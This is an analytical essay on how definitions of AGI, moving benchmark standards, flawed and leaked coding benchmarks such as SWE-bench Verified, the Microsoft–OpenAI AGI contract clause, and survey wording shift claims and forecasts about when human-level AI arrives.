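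People who think AI has already reached human-level general intelligence need not expect any particular pace of progress, because Chen and colleagues' definition does not require acceleration. People who deny that there is a single line to cross expect abilities to keep developing separately, so AI could complete much longer programming tasks without gaining better judgement. It would count against this second view if AI-designed tests became useful to METR's staff soon after each big gain in programming.

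## Whether the standards were moved for good reasons

People who think AI has already matched human intelligence often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts by picking a new standard each time a machine meets the old one. The history of the tests fits this accusation, but it would look much the same if researchers had found that the tests measured intelligence poorly and replaced them with better ones.

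### The charge

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called the AI effect an "odd paradox", because other fields absorb each solution, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Speech recognition, for example, was a central AI problem until it worked reliably, and then it became ordinary engineering. Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people regard a system as "just computation" as soon as they understand it.

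Taken literally, Tesler's remark means that no machine could ever be intelligent, because anything a machine managed to do would no longer count as intelligence. Chen and colleagues complained in *Nature* about hypotheses that are revised in this way each time a machine succeeds. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares these revisions to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained.

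In Scientific American, the writer Deni Ellis Béchard described a friend's suggestion that if people in 1995 could see today's AI, most would call it humanlike. They probably would, so the standard has changed since then. But people in 1995 had never seen a machine that wrote fluently and still made elementary mistakes, so their first impression might not be the better judgement.

Part of what McCorduck described is harmless, since any research field works on its unsolved problems. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) makes the more serious accusation that people are changing the definition of intelligence, apparently on purpose, to exclude the most advanced AI.

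### Does news about AI change what people value?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in a series of studies with 5,111 participants. They listed 20 human attributes, ten meant to be shared with AI, such as logic, language and memory, and ten meant to be distinctive of humans, such as humour, morality and love (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

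In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Further experiments checked other explanations, for instance that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

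These results support only part of the charge. Santoro and Monin expected ratings of the shared attributes to fall, but they didn't. Participants rated love and humour higher after reading about AI but did not rate logic lower, whereas in the AI effect that McCorduck and Tesler described, people downgrade whatever machines can do. The ratings also concerned being human, and someone can consider love essential to that without requiring it of an intelligent machine.

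The effect may also be small. Simmons's article and the researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology give its direction but not its size. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of only a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant.

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wondered whether regular users would react differently. Results from two later studies, which used different questions, point the other way. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) questioned people before and after showing them a language model's answers. Afterwards, they rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly, but considered these abilities less unique to humans. The sample was 133 people, according to a post with the same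 title by the psychologist pilyoung. Some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

The other study, *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* (Pan, Xu and Ward, 2025), surveyed 487 American teenagers. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated humans an average of 3.8 points above AI for the ability to plan and act on purpose. The gap was about 0.6 points smaller for each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, mainly because heavier users rated AI more highly. The survey can't show whether using AI changed their views or whether teenagers who already saw AI as humanlike used it more.

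Researchers, who design most of the tests, may have different motives from the public. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed researchers and found that groups with different research interests largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence. Most respondents did not consider the language models of the time intelligent. If researchers picked criteria to suit their own work, the groups would probably disagree more, though the survey can't rule out a bias they all share.

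### Tests as proxies

The main defence of changing a test is that the test was only a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want to know. People who are good at chess tend to be good at planning and learning, but the same need not be true of machines.

Hofstadter's guess that winning at chess required general intelligence was reasonable in 1979, but Deep Blue, a program that could do nothing but play chess, refuted it. Dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was then the right response to the evidence.

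Deep Blue's reliance on brute force, which critics also objected to, is a weaker reason for dropping chess as a test of intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* argues in reply that evolution also used a kind of brute force to produce the human brain. Even a program that played chess exactly as Kasparov did would have been a poor sign of general intelligence if it could do nothing else.

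Exams rest on a further assumption, which is that the candidates haven't seen the questions. Suppose that a share $m$ of the questions has leaked into a model's training data and that the model remembers those answers perfectly. If it can solve a share $k$ of unfamiliar questions, its score is

$$m + (1 - m)k$$

A model that has memorized the answers to 60% of an exam's questions and can solve half of the rest scores 80%. A model that has seen none of the questions but can solve 80% of them gets the same score. On a new exam, the first model would drop to 50%.

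### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had leaked answers as well as faulty questions. Each problem is a real bug or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets the description and the code, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the test as a cleaned-up version of a 2023 benchmark. Experienced engineers had checked 1,699 of the original problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

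By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them were flawed. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't give, such as a function named "get_annotation". Others checked for the repair of additional faults that the model hadn't been told about.

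That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that was in the project's later release notes but not in the problem description. To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of it from memory. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated the description and the official solution, including the line numbers. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in those six months.

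OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

The company competes on these tests, so its motives deserve some suspicion. But it published examples that others can check, and it gave up a benchmark it had helped make. The faults also affected scores in both directions, since bad tests lowered them and leaked answers raised them. The first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but could easily miss ones that were too lenient. The second audit did find tests lenient enough to pass incomplete solutions.

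### Telling a correction from an evasion

After any success, someone can claim that the test was a poor proxy. Four questions help to judge whether a new standard is a correction or an evasion:

1. Did its author state it before the result?
2. Does it name a failure that other people can check?
3. Would humans pass it?
4. Does its author say what would count as success?

The timing matters because someone who chooses a test after seeing the results can choose one that the machine failed. Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 tests, independently of the others. It will probably pass a test chosen in advance, but the chance that it fails at least one of the 20 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Enthusiasts can likewise choose a test that the machine passed. A machine with only a 5% chance of passing each test has the same 64% chance of passing at least one.

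Naming a checkable failure in advance also makes a test more severe, meaning a system without the claimed ability would probably fail it. *Position* (2024), a paper on unscientific claims about AGI, argues that claims of humanlike or superhuman intelligence need severe tests, and that a surprising result isn't enough.

The table applies the questions to three cases: a common objection that Monin mentioned to Simmons, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

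| | "It's just mimicry and pattern matching" | ARC-AGI-3 | Marcus's ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before the result? | No, people repeat it after each advance | Yes, when the best model scored 0.5% | Yes, in December 2024 |
| Checkable failure? | No | Yes, failing to finish a game or taking more actions than people | Mostly, though "Oscar-calibre" is a matter of taste |
| Would humans pass? | Unclear, since people also learn by imitation | Some would, but the average tester wouldn't get full marks | A typical adult might manage four |
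| Success defined? | No | Yes for the benchmark, not for AGI | Yes, eight tasks by the end of 2027 |

The pattern-matching objection does badly on all four questions. It may still be true, but a critic who uses it against a machine has to say what a mere pattern matcher could not do.

ARC Prize had much better reasons for introducing ARC-AGI-3. It has kept to its general standard from 2024, even though going from one version of ARC-AGI to the next looks like moving the goalposts. Each version is another attempt to find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. But ARC Prize hasn't said how long people would have to search without success before it accepted that no such tasks were left.

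The bet is fair about timing and success but demands more than most people can do.

### Standards that move down

Companies sometimes have reasons to make a standard easier to meet. According to Musser, the AI field used to redefine the boundary between humans and machines after every advance to keep the two distinct, but the leading laboratories now try to remove the distinction.

OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that would master more fields than any one human, each at the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". Greg Brockman, who wrote that announcement, gave no test for AGI when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra may meet the 2019 description in some fields, but its uneven results on practical work make it hard to argue that it meets the whole description.

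The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Some months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. This goal is more specific than AGI, which is an improvement, but a company that defines its goal afterwards can fit the definition to whatever it has built.

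Other people use the word for something more demanding. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), Musk set a very high standard in September, when he said he expected AI to be able to do all digital work on its own by the end of 2027. No single person can do all of that work. Speakers can therefore disagree widely about whether the same model counts as AGI.

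### AGI as a clause in a contract

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI also affected how Microsoft and OpenAI shared technology and money. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing but didn't want to become a product company. It agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI could refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission to make AGI benefit everyone.

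According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave the board of its nonprofit, which then had six members, the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Any system that the board declared to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences. The board was to use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which left it much discretion.

A later agreement seems to have added a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI couldn't declare AGI and cut Microsoft off before its technology could earn them their full return.

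In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of it (Microsoft, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not reveal who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

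Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. The table compares the published terms of the two agreements.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
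| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud services for OpenAI's products | Microsoft's Azure only, until AGI, for access to the models through other companies' software | Any provider |
| Who verifies AGI | An independent panel | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict that AGI had arrived and Microsoft from a late one, because the verdict would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. An outside panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict, but it would have had to settle a question on which researchers disagree, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

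Under the terms announced in April, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause no longer applied, which Brockman confirmed in September. OpenAI gave flexibility and predictability as its reasons for the new terms, which also let it sell through Microsoft's competitors. The change therefore doesn't prove that AGI can't be defined, though it meant that neither company had to define it.

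It also reduced the consequences of claiming that AGI had arrived. If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it. By the time Brockman and Huang spoke, nothing in the contract depended on whether they were right.

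## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to decide what it means, although Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need to settle the question. Two people who agree on how fast AI is improving can still give dates years apart because they have different levels of ability in mind.

### A higher bar on the same curve

Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every $T$ months. If one forecaster requires a level $m$ times as high as another does, the stricter forecaster's date is later by

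$$\Delta t = T \log_2 m$$

Doubling the bar costs one doubling time, and raising it eightfold costs three.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizon to forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had thought this would require a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. In early 2026 he cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The lower requirement meant about 1.58 fewer doublings ($\log_2 3$), and he expected one doubling every 4 months, so this change alone brought his date forward by about 6 months.

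Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the horizon required for an "automated coder" while keeping the definition the same. This moves the date just as an easier definition would.

In the same update, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which matters more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the best 80% horizon in April 2026 at 1.5 hours. Three working years are about 6,000 hours, or 12 doublings away, so taking 1.5 months off each doubling brings the date forward by 18 months. The group's model is more complicated, since growth in it can speed up. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gives the event an even chance, moved about a year and a half earlier in total, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

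The slower the trend, the more the bar matters.

| Bar raised by a factor of | Delay if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 11 months | 3.2 years |
| 20 | 17 months | 2.5 years | 8.6 years |
| 100 | 27 months | 3.9 years | 13.3 years |

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is around 20 times as long on programming tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the companies' work. Forecasts based on these two kinds of task would differ by about two years if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and by more than three if it doubles every 7.

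If growth is explosive, the choice of definition hardly changes the forecast date. In the earlier example of three growth curves, raising the required level from 4 to 16 delays the date by nine months on the explosive curve and by 16 years on the one that slows down. People who expect a gradual change therefore need a more precise definition than people who expect an intelligence explosion.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because its threshold for an automated coder was less uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. An automated coder would need an uplift of about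 20, so uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group's full model uses a threshold of 32, which delays the date by less than four months.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Survey wording has moved dates much further than this. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore how quickly people would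 adopt it.

The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labor an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

Surveys from other years also found a gap between the two forecasts. In 2022, the forecast dates were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labor. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which the forecasts were 45 years away for high-level machine intelligence and 122 for full automation of labor.

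Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a particular surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have thought of occupations as physical and tasks as mental, or have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only when it would be feasible.

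The form of the answer also moved the forecast date. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

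The researchers' way of combining answers also makes a 50% date sensitive to respondents who think full automation is very unlikely. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If 45% of respondents gave full automation almost no chance this century, the average could reach 50% only once the others put the probability at about 91%. This may help explain why the two 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are much closer together than the 50% dates.

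These surveys are now mainly a record of what researchers believed at the time. In 2023 they expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics when asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts a more careful question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

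Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the even-odds date is when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional date is roughly 2057. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes their forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

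The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark. Superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Everyone was using the same definition, so the nine-year spread reflects different beliefs about AI. AI was already progressing faster than the panel expected. The median expert forecast that the task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey had closed.

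Careful definitions don't fix every framing problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects to an earlier question in which panellists chose among scenarios for 2030. According to the post, even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so a panellist who expected much less had no suitable option.

### An Atari game and a model car

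The forecasting site Metaculus tries to prevent such confusion with resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding when a predicted event has happened. Its two main questions about AGI are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and the harder *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Question | Test | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
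|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Probably met, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| Weakly general AI | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas | Probably met |
| Weakly general AI | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SATs in the training data | Ability far exceeded, but the condition on training data is doubtful |
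| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| General AI | A two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| General AI | Assemble a complicated model car, a Ferrari 312 T4 | No accepted demonstration |
| General AI | An average of 90% on a 57-subject exam, and at least 75% in every subject | Probably met or close |
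| General AI | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt | Probably met or close |

One system has to pass all four tests to count as weakly general AI, so the last test it passes sets the date. Blockchain News reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick listed several of the criteria as already met in February 2026. One of the tests is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which gives out points so rarely that a program pressing buttons at random learns almost nothing. This made it a famous obstacle for the game-playing programs of the 2010s. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that leading models could now learn such a game, although Montezuma's Revenge doesn't wait for each move as the ARC-AGI-3 games do. Laboratories also have little to gain from trying, and that alone could leave "weakly general AI" unannounced for years.

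The SAT condition may be even more awkward, because a model trained on most of the public internet has probably seen more than ten SATs. A strict judge could therefore reject every leading model, however good it is at mathematics.

Under the fine print, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, the question also resolves as "yes" if a system's developers state confidently and credibly that the system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote.

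| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

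AI improved enormously between February 2025 and June 2026, yet the forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by about two years. Forecasters probably saw that the question was still open even though most of its criteria had been within reach for some time, and concluded that the rest would take a while for reasons unrelated to ability. They seem unlikely to have lowered their opinion of AI, given its progress.

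The latest of these forecasts gives a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrives before 23 September 2026. That date has passed, but the official arrival date could still turn out to be earlier. It will be the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept the system much later.

Metaculus has a third question, about how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will come. The median is 28 months, which, counted from September 2027, gives January 2030. The median for general AI is ten months later. Taken literally, the forecasters expect a superintelligence before a system that can chat for two hours and build a model car. This isn't a strict contradiction, because medians from different groups of people don't add up exactly, but it suggests how far one physical test can delay a forecast date.

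80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* has a similar criticism of the robotics condition, and adds that the definition is too easy in other ways. It doesn't require an AI to pursue a long project or have new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters are also unusually interested in AI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048.

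### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project dates a series of milestones, each harder than the one before.

| Milestone | When an AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
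| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is much better than those experts |

The first two are specific in the way Toner recommends, since they depend on what a company would choose if it had to. But companies don't have to choose, and outsiders can only guess what they would do.

The group's published dates have moved in both directions since April 2025.

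| Published | Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: Kokotajlo 2028 | Unclear |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
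| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027, according to all the authors | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the scenario was being written. The title was therefore already out of date when the scenario appeared, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. By the start of 2026, he did not expect even an automated coder before late 2029. Since automated coding should come before an intelligence explosion, his forecast had slipped by more than the difference between 2028 and late 2029.

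The forecasts of January and April 2026 are for the same milestone, so the difference between them is a real change of belief. The August forecast is harder to interpret because the forecasters switched to new methods and also clarified that they were now forecasting a world in which nothing but technology limits progress. They hadn't applied this condition consistently before. Kokotajlo's date moved seven months earlier, and some of that shift could come from the condition.

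By the arithmetic used for the expert panel, if Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance to a pause lasting many years, his overall even-odds date would be the date by which his August forecast reached 62.5%. That forecast gave 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, so the pause would delay the even-odds date by up to nine months. A fairly small chance of political action can therefore move the date as much as his forecast moved from April to August.

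In November the milestone became a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo's date stayed in 2027, although he had previously given that milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved furthest. In August he thought even an automated coder was as likely as not to take until 2030, but by November he thought the harder milestone would probably come in 2027. This was almost entirely a change of belief, and the largest single reason was METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

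Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives an earlier median, February 2027, when they keep only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. If they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moves later, because the growth between the two months is then slower than in most of the futures they kept before. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on an estimate that METR considers very uncertain.

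The authors also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In April they had defined it by "virtually all cognitive tasks", and in November they also described it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The last few tasks between "virtually all" and "all" could take years to automate.

### 2027 or 2040?

On 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. These dates are for different events, so the 13-year gap between them is not a direct measure of how much the two disagree.

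Both men also estimated the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

A rough calculation can divide up the 13-year gap. If Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is equally likely in every year until it happens, a 20% chance by the end of 2028 implies an even chance by about the middle of 2033. About six years of the gap would then come from different beliefs about AI, and the other seven from the difference between an intelligence explosion and full automation. This split could easily be wrong, because if Erdil thinks an explosion will either come very soon or take decades, his median for it is later than 2033, and more of the gap comes from different beliefs about AI.

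Erdil's standard for automation is demanding. In an April 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said the date for a "drop-in remote worker" depends on whether it must do most remote work or literally everything. "I'm saying literally everything," Erdil replied. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why that should take another 30 years. If the 2040 date refers to something similar, Erdil's forecast date has also moved much earlier since then.

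Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store for computer games. Such an AI could presumably handle an old Atari game too, so he could consistently expect "weakly general AI" in Metaculus's sense by 2027 and full automation in 2040.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, used another standard that month. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. This is close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for top-expert-dominating AI, though Christiano's standard is based on power rather than skill.

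### What a forecast has to state

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months. The last of the nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it comes without a definition. This is odd, because the report grades itself more honestly than most. It counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

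The table compares it with four other forecasts.

| | Every task (2023 survey) | AGI (2026 expert panel) | General AI (Metaculus) | Superhuman AI researcher | "AGI 2027" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Four tests, one physical | AI research | Not stated |
| Human comparison | Human workers | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 | Differs by test | The world's best researchers, without AI | Not stated |
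| Cost | Below human | Up to five times human | Not stated | Left to the company | Not stated |
| One system or many | Not stated | One | One | Many allowed | Not stated |
| Demonstration or deployment | Feasible to build | On sale | Demonstration or developers' statement | A company's preference | Not stated |
| Policy assumption | No major disruption to science | None | None | No deliberate slowdown | Not stated |
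| Date | 2047 | 2050, if before 2100 | November 2030 | Likely 2027 | 2027 |

A definition that compares machines with people needs to specify a year as well as a group, because the standard rises as people who work with AI get better at their jobs. The expert panel used human performance in 2025. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The survey also let machines meet the standard "collectively", so a collection of narrow programs could have met it.

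A stricter limit on cost makes the forecast date later, as any stricter requirement does. The 2023 survey required machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the expert panel allowed them to cost five times as much. If the price of a given ability halved every six months (an invented rate), it would take about 14 months to fall from five times the human cost to the same cost.

The requirement that the system be on sale could matter more than its price. If a company kept its best model for its own research, that model might meet every other standard on the panel's list and still not qualify as AGI under the panel's definition.

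A vague forecast can sometimes be made precise afterwards. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to state the company's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to test. It also described what would have to happen along the way, so that people could judge the forecast before its final date. Forecasts about measurable things are already easy to score. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public did worst over the previous 18 months because they expected too little progress. AI experts also expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

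Policy assumptions are the hardest to check. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, which it also advocates. If governments or companies do slow down that much, the forecast no longer applies and can't be scored. The project would therefore have to say in advance how large a slowdown cancels the forecast. Otherwise it could blame any miss on a small slowdown.
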